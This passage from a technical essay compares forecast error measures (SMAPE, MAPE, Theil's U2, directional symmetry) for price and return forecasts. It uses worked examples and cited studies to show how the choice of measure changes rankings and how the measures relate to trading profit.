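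$$\text{SMAPE}_{\text{no change}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma\sqrt{h}\approx 0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$$

| Daily standard deviation | 1 day ahead (%) | 5 days (%) | 21 days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, a calm currency pair | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.83 |
| 1%, a share index | 0.80 | 1.78 | 3.66 |
| 4%, a volatile cryptocurrency | 3.19 | 7.14 | 14.63 |

A SMAPE of 1 per cent one day ahead would be poor for the share index and extraordinarily good for the cryptocurrency. Scores are lower one hour ahead. Saidd reports an hourly standard deviation of 0.235 per cent for the S&P 500, so the no-change forecast would score about 0.19 per cent if returns were normally distributed. Real returns include more extreme moves, which usually makes the average absolute return, and therefore the score, somewhat smaller for the same standard deviation.

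Smoothing the prices lowers the score further. If $s_t$ is the average price over the last 30 days, moving forward a day replaces only one of the 30 prices, so

$$s_t-s_{t-1}=\frac{y_t-y_{t-30}}{30}$$

If a price has fallen by 6 per cent in 30 days, the average therefore falls by only about 0.2 per cent in a day.

*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on Polish asking prices smoothed in this way. The data covered 357 products, nearly all smartphones and laptops. At horizons of one to seven days, all the models had a MAPE near 0.72 per cent, and the no-change forecast was competitive. At 365 days, the neural network N-BEATS had a MAPE of 8.51 per cent, against 14.94 per cent for the best of the statistical baselines, which included the no-change forecast. N-BEATS's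 one-year forecasts had about twelve times the percentage error of the short-horizon forecasts, but only they improved greatly on the simple alternatives.

### SMAPE on returns

Applying SMAPE to returns creates the opposite problem, because the denominator is then tiny. As with negative electricity prices, any forecast with the wrong sign scores exactly 200 per cent. A forecast of +0.01 per cent before a return of −0.01 per cent scores the same as a forecast of +10 per cent before a return of −10 per cent. The no-change forecast, which predicts a return of zero, also scores 200 per cent whenever the price moves.

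Here are the scores for the five-day example. SMAPE is the same for returns as for price changes because the actual and forecast changes are both divided by yesterday's price, which cancels out.

| Forecast | SMAPE on prices (%) | SMAPE on returns (%) | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 122.1 | 0.98 |
| C | 2.90 | 167.1 | 0.64 |
| No change | 3.05 | 200.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 5.22 | 123.1 | 1.16 |

B has the worst SMAPE on prices, but its SMAPE on returns is nearly as good as A's because B always predicted the right sign. C has the lowest squared error, but its SMAPE on returns is much worse than both.

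The no-change forecast gets the worst possible SMAPE on returns, 200, so even guesses can beat it. Suppose a price rises or falls by 1 per cent every day, and a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to predict +1 or −1 per cent. Half the forecasts are perfect and half score 200, for an average of 100. That is half the SMAPE of the no-change forecast, but the mean squared error is twice as large, and U2 is 1.41.

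Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see papers at leading conferences use MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, where it is clearly unsuitable. Returns written as fractions nearly always fall in that range. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses a modified SMAPE, with a constant of 0.1 in the denominator, to handle demand figures near zero. On returns, such a constant would make the score depend on units, because 0.1 is ten times a return written as 0.01 but a tenth of the same return written as 1 per cent.

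U2 avoids the problem because it gives the same result for prices and price changes. For returns, the natural benchmark is a constant forecast of zero. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* measures skill against this benchmark using mean absolute error, so a negative score means predicting zero every day would have been more accurate.

### Published models with low percentage errors

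Chen and colleagues cite a published stock-price model with an error of 1.3 per cent. The price's average daily move was about 1.2 per cent, so a forecast of no change would have been slightly more accurate.

Their other example is less convincing. A model of share indices had an RMSE of 84 when the indices fluctuated by 83 on average, and Chen and colleagues again conclude that the model's error was larger. But RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error and is usually well above it. If 83 is the average absolute move, the no-change forecast probably had an RMSE above 84, and the model may have been more accurate.

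In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500. They used daily data from January 2006 to July 2025, training on the first 80 per cent and testing on the last 966 trading days. The inputs were the latest close, five economic and market indicators such as interest rates and unemployment, and three technical indicators calculated from past prices.

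Sitaula and Opitz compared five kinds of linear regression with two kinds of neural network. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward, and an LSTM is an RNN designed to retain that information for longer. They tried 24 network designs and trained each one 30 times from different random starting points, for a total of 720 networks. The network scores below are averages over the 30 runs, and the last column is each RMSE divided by the RMSE of the no-change forecast.

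| Forecast | MAPE (%) | RMSE (index points) | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.817 | 53.16 | 1.000 |
| Three-layer RNN | 0.837 | 53.97 | 1.015 |
| Single-layer LSTM | 0.843 | 54.06 | 1.017 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 0.847 | 54.41 | 1.024 |
| Lasso (linear) | 0.864 | 54.63 | 1.028 |
| Single-layer RNN | 0.881 | 56.27 | 1.059 |

Every model had a MAPE below 1 per cent, but none beat the no-change forecast. MAPE and RMSE rank these six forecasts in the same order, so the percentages are not misleading as long as the no-change forecast in the first row is included. Without it, a reader could not tell that a MAPE of 0.837 per cent was no better than forecasting no change.

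The differences between the networks' errors and those of a no-change forecast are small enough to be due to chance. Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs and, separately, ten three-layer RNNs, which lowered the RMSE to 53.90 and 53.71. They then used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two forecasts' squared errors is larger than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.18 and 0.25, so there is no good evidence that the networks were either worse or better than the no-change forecast.

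They also describe two practices that make such models look much better in other papers. Some researchers report only the best of many training runs. One of the 180 single-layer RNNs had an RMSE of 52.99, just below the no-change forecast's 53.16, although no design beat the no-change forecast on average. Other researchers smooth the test prices before scoring the forecasts, which Sitaula and Opitz estimate can take 10 to 20 points off the RMSE. They estimate that the two practices together can lower an RMSE from about 55 to about 34. Dividing 34 by 53.16 would give an apparent U2 of 0.64.

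### How the price level affects rankings

Percentage errors can also change which forecast ranks higher, because they give more weight to periods when the price was low. Chen and colleagues show this with ten actual values that grow from 2 to 144. One forecast is 20 per cent too high every time. The other has the same ten absolute errors in reverse order, so it misses by 28.8 when the actual value is 2 and by 0.4 when it is 144. MAE, RMSE, MASE and U2 are the same for both forecasts, but MAPE is 20 per cent for the first and about 239 per cent for the second. If the second forecast's errors are also all overestimates, SMAPE is 18.2 per cent for the first and 53.6 per cent for the second.

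As with high and low forecasts, the choice between percentage error and error in money depends on whether the user thinks in returns or in money. Percentages make sense for a share index that grows over a long test. The S&P 500 rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000 in Sitaula and Opitz's test period, and they chose MAPE partly to compare periods with different price levels. Percentages make less sense for electricity because, as *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) observes, costs in most electricity trading grow in proportion to the error in money.

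*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compares Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with competing methods on 7,200 simulated series. The series were generated from nine known processes, so the model could not have seen them in training. Each had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and six methods forecast its next 12 values.

One process resembles a share price, with lasting shocks like those of a random walk, an upward drift and some momentum. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MAPE on it, at 9.21 per cent, against 9.39 for an equal-weight combination of three statistical methods. But the average of the published MASE figures over the four lengths was lower for the combination, at 4.26 against 4.31 for TimesFM-3. The price level probably explains part of this disagreement between the measures. The combination did better than TimesFM-3 on the two longer lengths, where the price had more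 time to drift upwards, and the same error is a smaller percentage of a higher price. The gap in MASE is too small to show which method is better.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory point to a different, seasonal process and attribute the change in ranking to MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. But they compare MAPE averaged over all four lengths with MASE for only the three longer ones. When MASE is also averaged over all four, repeating last season's value comes first and TimesFM-3 second on both measures.

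### The case for percentages

Advocates of percentage errors can reply that users need to know how large the errors will be. If a factory expects to spend 100,000 euros on copper and the typical error is 2.4 per cent, it should be prepared for the bill to differ by about 2,400 euros. The factory could not work out that amount from a U2 of 0.98.

Buczyński and colleagues prefer percentages because non-technical staff have to act on the forecasts, and because the same company prices phones at 300 zlotys and laptops at 6,000. *News Sentiment Embeddings for Stock Price Forecasting* (2025) likewise calls SMAPE more intuitive for financial uses. These are good reasons to report a percentage, but a low percentage error does not show that a forecast is skilful. The factory needs SMAPE to plan its budget, but it also has to compare the forecast with one of no change to decide whether the forecast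 is worth paying for.

Printing the no-change forecast's SMAPE beside the model's meets both needs. Dividing the model's SMAPE by the no-change forecast's almost removes the effect of the price level. In the five-day example, A scores 2.40 per cent and the no-change forecast 3.05, a ratio of 0.79. With 900 added to every price, the scores fall to 0.25 and 0.32, but the ratio of the unrounded scores is still 0.79. This comparison works for prices but not for returns, where the no-change forecast scores 200 per cent however small the moves.

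### Averaging over many assets

Scale matters even more when a forecaster averages scores over many assets. Suppose methods X, Y and Z each forecast an expensive share, a cheap share and a cryptocurrency. These are invented mean absolute errors in dollars, with the same number of forecasts for each asset.

| Asset and price | No change | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive share, 5,000 | 40 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
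| Cheap share, 20 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Cryptocurrency, 1 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average error in dollars | 13.48 | 10.83 | 14.83 | 12.14 |
| Average percentage error | 2.60 | 2.78 | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| Geometric mean of ratios to no change | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

X has the lowest average error in dollars because it does well on the expensive share, and the other two assets add little to that average. Y has the lowest average percentage error because it does well on the cryptocurrency, which moves by 5 per cent a day. Z beats the no-change forecast on both shares and matches it on the cryptocurrency, but ranks first only when each asset's error is compared with its own no-change error before averaging.

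*Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) divides the sum of a model's absolute errors by the sum of the absolute price moves, and describes this as removing differences in volatility between markets. It does so if the ratio is calculated for each market before the results are combined. If errors and moves are summed across markets first, the markets with the largest moves dominate both sums. In the example, this would give 0.80 for X, 0.90 for Z and 1.10 for Y, the same order as the average error in dollars.

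Ratios should also be averaged with the geometric mean. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, consider a method whose MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and twice the benchmark's on another. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which suggests the method is 25 per cent worse. If the method and the benchmark swap places, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the average is again 1.25, so each appears worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which indicates that they are equally accurate.

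They recommend calculating the relative MAE $r_i$ for each series $i$ over the test period, and then taking a geometric mean weighted by the number of forecasts $n_i$:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

A forecaster can average U2 over assets in the same way.

The method of averaging errors can reverse a conclusion. Davydenko and Fildes studied 6,882 computer-generated monthly sales forecasts for 412 products, all of which experts had then adjusted by hand. MAPE rose from 47.9 to 56.9 per cent after the adjustments, which suggests that the experts made the forecasts worse. But the average relative MAE was 0.90, which indicates that they improved accuracy by 10 per cent.

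Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict when they scored 22 methods and the no-change forecast on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. Single exponential smoothing, an average of past values that gives more weight to recent ones, came first on RMSE and 21st on average relative MAE. The Theta method came 11th on RMSE and first on average relative MAE. After they trimmed the most extreme 3 per cent of errors, Theta rose to second on RMSE, so a small share of the errors had largely determined its original rank.

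A geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme ratios without removing it. The geometric mean is 1.23 for the earlier example of nine series with a U2 of 0.9 and one with a U2 of 20, which still makes the forecasts look worse than a no-change forecast. When the log ratios do not follow a normal distribution, Davydenko and Fildes recommend leaving out the highest and lowest 5 per cent. With only ten series, dropping the single highest and lowest values gives a geometric mean of 0.9.

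## Large misses, correct direction and trading profit

On day 5 of the five-day example, the price jumps from 102 to 112. That day makes up 20 per cent of a DS score, but 61 per cent of the no-change forecast's total SMAPE and 91 per cent of the squared errors behind its Theil's U. Forecasters disagree about how much such a day should count, and the choice affects who ranks first and which number a forecaster should state.

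### How each measure weights a miss

DS gives every wrong direction the same weight. SMAPE grows almost in proportion to the error and flattens when the error is very large. Theil's U depends on squared errors, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The table shows how much each error counts relative to an error of 1 when a forecast of 100 is too low. The DS column assumes the direction was wrong.

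| Size of error | DS | SMAPE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 | 40.2 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 67.0 | 10,000 |

Share and currency prices rarely move by more than a few per cent in a day, so SMAPE's flattening at large errors seldom matters for them, and SMAPE is in effect a proportional measure.

The different weights explain why A beats C on SMAPE but loses to it on Theil's U. A missed by 10.1 on day 5, and it would have ranked above C on squared error only if that miss had been smaller than 6.5. On SMAPE, A could have been as much as 12.6 too low that day and still have ranked first.

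A single day matters less in a longer test, but it can still make up most of the total squared error. Suppose an index moves by 1 per cent on 249 days and falls by 20 per cent on one day, roughly as the S&P 500 did on 19 October 1987. That day accounts for 0.4 per cent of the periods, 7 per cent of the no-change forecast's total absolute error and 62 per cent of its total squared error.

### Should large errors count for more?

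One argument for squaring is that large losses do more than proportional damage. A futures trader puts down a deposit (margin), and the exchange settles gains and losses every day. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, assume a margin of 10 per cent of the contract price. At a price of 100, a trader who loses 2 a day for five days has time to add money or reduce the position, but one who loses 10 in a day loses the whole deposit at once, and the broker may then close the position. Both lose 10 in total, but the squared losses add up to 20 for the first trader and 100 for the second.

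Spikes in electricity prices can have a similar effect. A supplier that sells power to households at a fixed price has to buy whatever they use. Spikes often come on cold evenings when households use more, so the supplier pays the unexpectedly high price for an unusually large quantity.

According to the cash machine study, *ATM Cash demand forecasting in an Indian Bank*, Theil's U is useful in practice because the extra weight it gives to large errors helps eliminate models that make them. Squaring also has a mathematical justification. A loss that is smallest at zero error and rises smoothly on both sides is usually close to proportional to the squared error when errors are small. But this argument does not extend to large errors, which are the ones in dispute.

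The main argument against squaring errors is that one day can decide the ranking, and the result on that day may be luck. C ranks first on Theil's U because it forecast 109 on day 5, and one good forecast is little evidence that C will catch the next jump. A jump that all the forecasters miss also hides differences between them, because it dominates both the numerator and the denominator of U2. A recording error can have the same effect. If someone recorded the last price as 1,120 instead of 112, all three forecasters would have a U2 between 0.99 and 1.00.

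Another flaw in the margin argument is treating forecast errors as trading losses. A trader's loss depends on the position and the price move, so a large forecast error can go with a large gain. B's largest error, 7, came on day 5, when a trader who followed B would have bought before the price rose by 10.

*On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* recommends a compromise that scores each forecast's direction but also considers the size of the actual move. The paper finds that this is more robust to outlying forecasts than traditional measures. An extreme forecast has little effect on the score because only its direction counts, but a jump in the actual price still has a large effect.

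### Which forecast scores best on each measure

Because the measures weight errors differently, the best forecast of an uncertain price depends on the measure. The mean of the possible prices is best for squared error and for Theil's U, whose denominator does not depend on the forecast. For SMAPE, the best forecast is usually close to the median. For DS, any number on the likelier side of the last price is equally good, so if the last price is 100 and a fall is more likely, a forecast of 99.99 is as good as one of 50.

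Kolassa argued in a commentary on the M4 competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), that different error measures can favor different forecasts. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) illustrates this with a skewed distribution whose mean is 2. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for MAE and 0.693 for MAPE.

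Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin published a simpler example using dice in Foresight, and a blog post by the software company SAS describes it. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE is 2. A business that judged its forecasters by MAPE would encourage them to forecast too low. SMAPE has the opposite bias here. Its best constant forecast is 4, which scores 46.2 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent for 3.5.

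Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a mismatch between forecast and measure can badly distort a comparison. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knows how the values are generated and forecasts the true mean each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | MAPE (%) |
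|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25,800,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139,600,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1,400,000 |

The pessimist has no skill but narrowly beats the statistician on MAE and easily beats her on MAPE. The statistician can still use her knowledge to improve her scores if she states a different number. Forecasting the median, which is 0.455 times the mean, would lower her MAE to 0.86. For MAPE, she should forecast a number barely above zero, which scores 100 per cent.

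Gneiting's values are squares of normally distributed numbers, so they are far more skewed than a share price one day ahead, and many are close to zero. The mean and median are much closer together in most short-horizon price forecasts. But the simulation shows that a forecaster can score poorly because they were predicting a different quantity from the one the measure favours.

The same problem arises when a computer chooses a model's settings. According to slides from the software company SAP (2016), minimising MAE when outcomes are skewed produces biased forecasts, and so does minimising MASE, because it is a rescaled MAE.

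Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either the measure they will be scored on or the quantity to forecast, such as the mean. Otherwise, academic and business forecasters may forecast different quantities. He counted 32 papers with suitable scores in the 2008 volume of the International Journal of Forecasting, of which 21 used squared error and 8 used percentage error. In a 2007 business survey, 9 per cent of respondents used squared error and 44 per cent used percentage error.

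### A likely small fall and a possible large rise

Suppose a price is 100 today. Tomorrow it will be 110 with probability 0.3 or 98 with probability 0.7. The mean is $0.3\times110+0.7\times98$, or 101.6, and the median is 98. The table gives the expected scores of four forecasts, with Theil's U calculated from expected squared errors. The last column is the average gain from buying one unit if the forecast is above 100, or selling one if it is below.

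| Forecast | SMAPE (%) | DS (%) | Theil's U | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3.46 | 70 | 1.15 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 4.27 | – | 1.00 | 0 |
| 101.6 | 4.91 | 30 | 0.96 | +1.6 |
| 110 | 8.08 | 30 | 1.75 | +1.6 |

A forecast of 98 is best on both SMAPE and DS. But in ten typical trades, a trader who sold on this forecast would gain 2 seven times and lose 10 three times, for a total loss of 16. A trader who bought on the forecast of 101.6 would be wrong seven times out of ten but gain 16 in total.

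Theil's U is the only one of the three measures that gives a better score to a forecast of 101.6 than to one of 98. It still does not measure profit, because a forecast of 110 leads to the same purchase as 101.6 but has the worst U in the table. A forecast of 98 is also reasonable for someone who wants the most likely price.

SMAPE and DS agree here because a median forecast also predicts the more likely direction. If the price is more likely to fall than to rise, the median is below the last price. The mean can still be above the last price if the distribution is skewed.

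Even moderate skewness can cause this at short horizons, because the average daily return is small. In the earlier example with a mean of 0.03 per cent, the chance of a rise was 51.2 per cent. If large rises are more common than large falls and the skewness is 1, the chance drops to about 45 per cent under Christoffersen and Diebold's approximation. Predicting "down" then gives the best expected DS, although buyers gain on average.

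Combining assets can also change which direction is more likely. Suppose an investor holds two independent shares that each follow the example above. Each is more likely to fall than to rise, but the chance that both fall is $0.7\times0.7$, or 49 per cent. In every other case, their combined value rises from 200 to at least 208. The median of the total is therefore 208, whereas the two medians add up to only 196. As *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* points out, only forecasts of the mean can be relied on to add up to the forecast for the total. A fund that adds up forecasts for its separate holdings therefore has good reason to use means and score them by squared error.

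### From forecasts to trades

The five-day example shows how poorly the accuracy measures can reflect trading profit. Suppose a trader buys one unit each day if the forecast is above the last price, sells one if it is below, and closes the position the next day. The table ignores trading costs.

| Forecaster | SMAPE (%) | DS (%) | U2 | Profit over five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.22 | 100 | 1.16 | +16 |
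| C | 2.90 | 20 | 0.64 | +4 |
| A | 2.40 | 40 | 0.98 | −8 |

The order by profit is the reverse of the order by SMAPE. DS correctly puts B first, but it ranks A above C because A was right twice and C only once. C's one success came on the day of the jump and was worth 10. Dorfman and McIntosh likewise point out that in futures markets, where volatility changes over time, when a forecast is right can matter more than how often it is right.

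Buying one unit every day would have earned 12, so most of B's profit came from a rising price. C made less than 12, even though it has the best U2.

U2 is more closely related to profit when the size of the trade depends on the size of the forecast. Let $P_t$ be the predicted change and $A_t$ the actual change, and suppose the trader buys $P_t$ units, or sells if $P_t$ is negative. The gain is $P_tA_t$. Larger positions are riskier and more expensive to trade, so subtract a charge of $\tfrac12P_t^2$. Adding up over the test period gives

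$$\sum\left(P_tA_t-\tfrac12P_t^2\right)=\tfrac12\sum A_t^2-\tfrac12\sum(A_t-P_t)^2=\tfrac12\left(1-U_2^2\right)\sum A_t^2$$

The net gain is positive exactly when U2 is below 1. In the example, the gain is 32.5 for C, 2.5 for A and −19.5 for B, the same ranking as by U2. B's directions were always right, but a trader who scaled positions to B's forecasts would have taken too much risk for the size of the moves.

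The best measure depends partly on how the trader uses the forecast. A trader who always trades one unit needs the forecast to get the direction right on days with large moves. If the trader trades more when the forecast change is larger, the forecast also needs to get the size right. The particular charge is an assumption, and a trader who had different costs or was less risk-averse would get a different ranking.

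### Studies of profit

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by RMSE and MAE. They found only very weak relationships between these measures and profits from using the forecasts. According to Dorfman and McIntosh, the forecasts covered US Treasury bill rates, and larger errors often went with higher profits. Directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit.

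The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* illustrates the finding with a variable that rises by 0.5 each period. A forecast of a rise of 100.5 has a far larger error than a forecast of a fall of 0.5, but it correctly leads an investor to buy. It would still be dangerous for anyone who used it to decide how much to buy.

Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, later reached a similar conclusion to Leitch and Tanner's for exchange rates. They estimated three models for 45 currency pairs and found that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. They also show that predicting the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade.

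Interest is one reason a trader can lose money on a correct forecast of direction. Suppose a trader borrows dollars at 5 per cent a year and lends yen at 1 per cent, expecting the yen to rise. If the yen rises by 3 per cent over the year, the forecast was right but the trader loses about 1 per cent. Over a single day the difference in interest is only about 0.01 per cent, so trading costs usually matter more.

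Dorfman and McIntosh estimated how much a given hit rate is worth. From daily prices of US corn and soybean futures, they generated artificial forecasts that were right a chosen percentage of the time, with the correct forecasts randomly placed. For each hit rate, they simulated 5,000 years of trading one contract, at a cost of 50 dollars for each purchase and sale. The following results are at 1988 prices for a trader who is almost indifferent to risk, so they are close to average profits.

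| Hit rate (%) | Corn (dollars a year) | Soybeans (dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −6,181 | −6,280 |
| 55 | −1,699 | 6,421 |
| 60 | 2,503 | 18,775 |
| 70 | 11,061 | 44,474 |
| 100 | 36,975 | 120,361 |

A hit rate of 55 per cent made money in soybeans but lost money in corn. Interpolating between the rows gives a break-even hit rate of about 57 per cent for corn and 52.5 per cent for soybeans. At a hit rate of 50 per cent, nearly all the loss comes from trading costs, because random forecasts change direction about every second day. The simulations assume that the chance of being right doesn't depend on the size of the move, so a real forecaster who is right more often on large moves could break even with a lower hit rate.

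Dorfman and McIntosh also tested how well different measures pick a forecaster. They had 68 quarterly hog-price forecasts from each of three sources: an economic model, a time-series model and university experts. In each of the last 64 quarters, they traded on whichever source had the best score over the previous four. Choosing by mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, and choosing by past profit earned $669. Choosing by expected profit adjusted for risk earned $669 to $911, depending on how much the trader disliked risk.

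They conclude that mean squared error is far inferior for this purpose, but their evidence is too weak for so strong a claim. The profits had a standard deviation of 2,000 to 2,200 dollars, so each average over 64 quarters has a standard error of about 260 dollars. The 328-dollar difference in average profit between choosing forecasts by squared error and choosing them by past profit could easily be luck, unless the two methods mostly picked the same forecasts.

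### A test based on profit

The Pesaran–Timmermann test asks whether a forecaster gets the direction right more often than chance would explain. Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, replaced hits with money. Let $r_t$ be the return in period $t$, and let $s_t$ be 1 if the forecast is for a return of zero or more and −1 if it is for a fall. A trader who buys or sells accordingly earns $s_tr_t$. The test statistic is

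$$EP=\frac{\overline{sr}-\bar{s}\,\bar{r}}{\sqrt{\frac{4}{n^2}\,p(1-p)\sum_{t=1}^{n}(r_t-\bar{r})^2}}$$

where bars are averages and $p$ is the share of periods in which the trader buys. The first term in the numerator is the trader's average return. The second is the expected return of someone who buys just as often but on randomly chosen days, so the test gives no credit for buying often in a rising market. If returns are unpredictable, $EP$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples.

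In the five-day example, with price changes as returns, C earned 0.8 a day. Buying on three random days out of five would have earned 0.48, so C's profit was slightly better than chance, although its hit rate of 20 per cent was well below the 52 per cent expected by chance. The statistic is 0.18 for C and 1.54 for B. Neither is significant, and five days are too few for the approximation anyway.

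In *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, Liu, Bu and colleagues compared the two tests on simulated returns, each depending slightly on the one before. With 1,000 observations and a 5 per cent significance level, the profit test detected the predictability in 40 per cent of samples and the directional test in 29 per cent. The profit test did better because it uses the size of the moves, which the directional test discards.

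But the profit test was less reliable when volatility changed over time, as it does in real markets. It indicated predictability in 8 to 9 per cent of samples that had none, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues corrected this with a bootstrap, which estimates the role of chance by resampling blocks of consecutive observations. The corrected test gave false positives in 3 to 5 per cent of these samples and detected real predictability in about half of the samples of 1,000 observations.

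They then applied it to monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1967 to 2012. Combining forecasts from 12 economic and financial variables significantly reduced the squared error, by 0.7 to 1 per cent compared with forecasting the historical average return. None of the combinations produced a significant trading profit. A model based on the return on long-term government bonds had a slightly higher squared error than the historical average, but trading on its forecasts earned a significant 6.7 per cent a year.

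Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement in squared error has no significant economic value. That may be right, but their test could easily have missed a real profit. In their simulations, where returns were somewhat more predictable than the actual returns, the corrected test detected a real profit in only 30 to 42 per cent of samples of 500 to 750 observations. The bond model's success could also be due to chance. They tried 12 variables in three types of model, and 36 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce one or two significant results on average even if no variable had any value.

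### How far rankings differ in published studies

The cash machine study compared nine methods on 40 machines, using the last 30 days as test data. These were the leading methods when the models also used the day of the week as an input.

| Method | SMAPE (%) | DS (%) | Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.48 | 63.45 | 0.34 |
| Convolutional neural network | 22.36 | 62.71 | 0.34 |
| LSTM | 22.56 | 62.13 | 0.32 |

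The random forest leads on SMAPE and DS, while the LSTM leads on Theil's U by 0.02. That lead is small compared with the variation of about 0.15 in each method's scores between machines. The study tested only the differences in SMAPE for significance. It describes the random forest and the two neural networks as similar, although its p-values of 0.009 and 0.031 favour the random forest.

SMAPE and Theil's U ranked the nine methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Without the day of the week, the correlation was only 0.52, and the random forest was first on SMAPE but sixth on Theil's U. The agreement between two measures can therefore change even when the data and the methods stay the same. Cash withdrawals also follow a weekly pattern that makes a no-change forecast easy to beat, so the scores near 0.3 are a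 poor guide to what is achievable for prices.

*Beyond One-Step-Ahead Forecasting* compared a random walk with nine neural-network methods on weekly crude oil prices, using 208 weeks of test data from 2008 to 2011. The best methods split the price series into smoother components and forecast each one separately. Some versions corrected for distortions at the ends of the series. "Direct" methods trained a separate model for each horizon from 4 to 24 weeks, and "joint" methods forecast all the weeks at once.

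| Rank | SMAPE | MASE | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrected, direct | Corrected, joint | Corrected, joint |
| 2 | Corrected, joint | Corrected, direct | Uncorrected, direct |
| 3 | Uncorrected, joint | Uncorrected, joint | Corrected, direct |

Only four methods fill the nine places, so the choice of measure mostly changed the order among the best. The random walk is the exception, because at 4 weeks it tied for second on SMAPE (3.21) but came last on MASE (3.69, when every other method scored below 0.9). In the study's significance test at 24 weeks, no method was clearly better than the random walk on SMAPE, but the random walk was clearly outperformed on MASE and DS.

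Weighting errors differently cannot plausibly explain such a large disagreement between SMAPE and MASE. At 4 weeks, one neural network's SMAPE was 1.8 times the random walk's, but its MASE was less than a quarter of the random walk's. Because MASE has the same denominator for every method, the network's average error in dollars would also have to be less than a quarter of the random walk's. Oil ranged from about 30 to 145 dollars in the test period, which is too narrow a range to explain the gap even if the network's errors all came at the lowest prices and the random walk's at the highest. The study probably calculated the two measures on different data or scales, which makes its MASE comparison with the random walk unreliable.

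## Choosing measures for a given forecasting task

The right measure depends on what the user will do with the forecast. Diebold and Lopez argue that a measure should reflect the losses that errors cause the user, rather than suit every purpose. They note that some researchers have looked for a single all-purpose measure because forecast rankings can change with both the measure and the horizon.

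Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed scoring forecasts by the average value the decision maker actually got from them. Their later paper, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), illustrates the idea with a decision that has two possible actions and two possible outcomes. Weather forecasters already evaluated forecasts this way, but Granger and Pesaran note in the later paper that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

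### Two outcomes and two actions

Suppose a factory needs a tonne of copper next week and can buy it now or wait. Buying now saves $G$ if the price rises and loses $D$ if it falls. If the probability of a rise is $p$, buying now is better on average when $pG>(1-p)D$, or

$$p>\frac{D}{G+D}$$

In the earlier example of a likely small fall and a possible large rise, $G$ is 10 and $D$ is 2, so the threshold is 17 per cent. The chance of a rise is 30 per cent, so the factory should buy now even though a fall is more likely.

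Suppose the price rises in 30 of 100 such weeks and falls in the other 70. A skilled forecaster predicts 24 of the rises but also predicts a rise in 28 of the weeks when the price falls.

| Forecast | DS (%) | Early purchases | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "down" | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled forecaster | 66 | 52 | 184 |
| Always "up" | 30 | 100 | 160 |

Always predicting a fall gives the best directional symmetry but saves the factory nothing. Following the skilled forecaster saves the most, and its advantage over always buying early grows if buying early adds costs. With a storage cost of 2 per early purchase, the factory would still save 80 by following the skilled forecaster but would lose 40 by always buying early.

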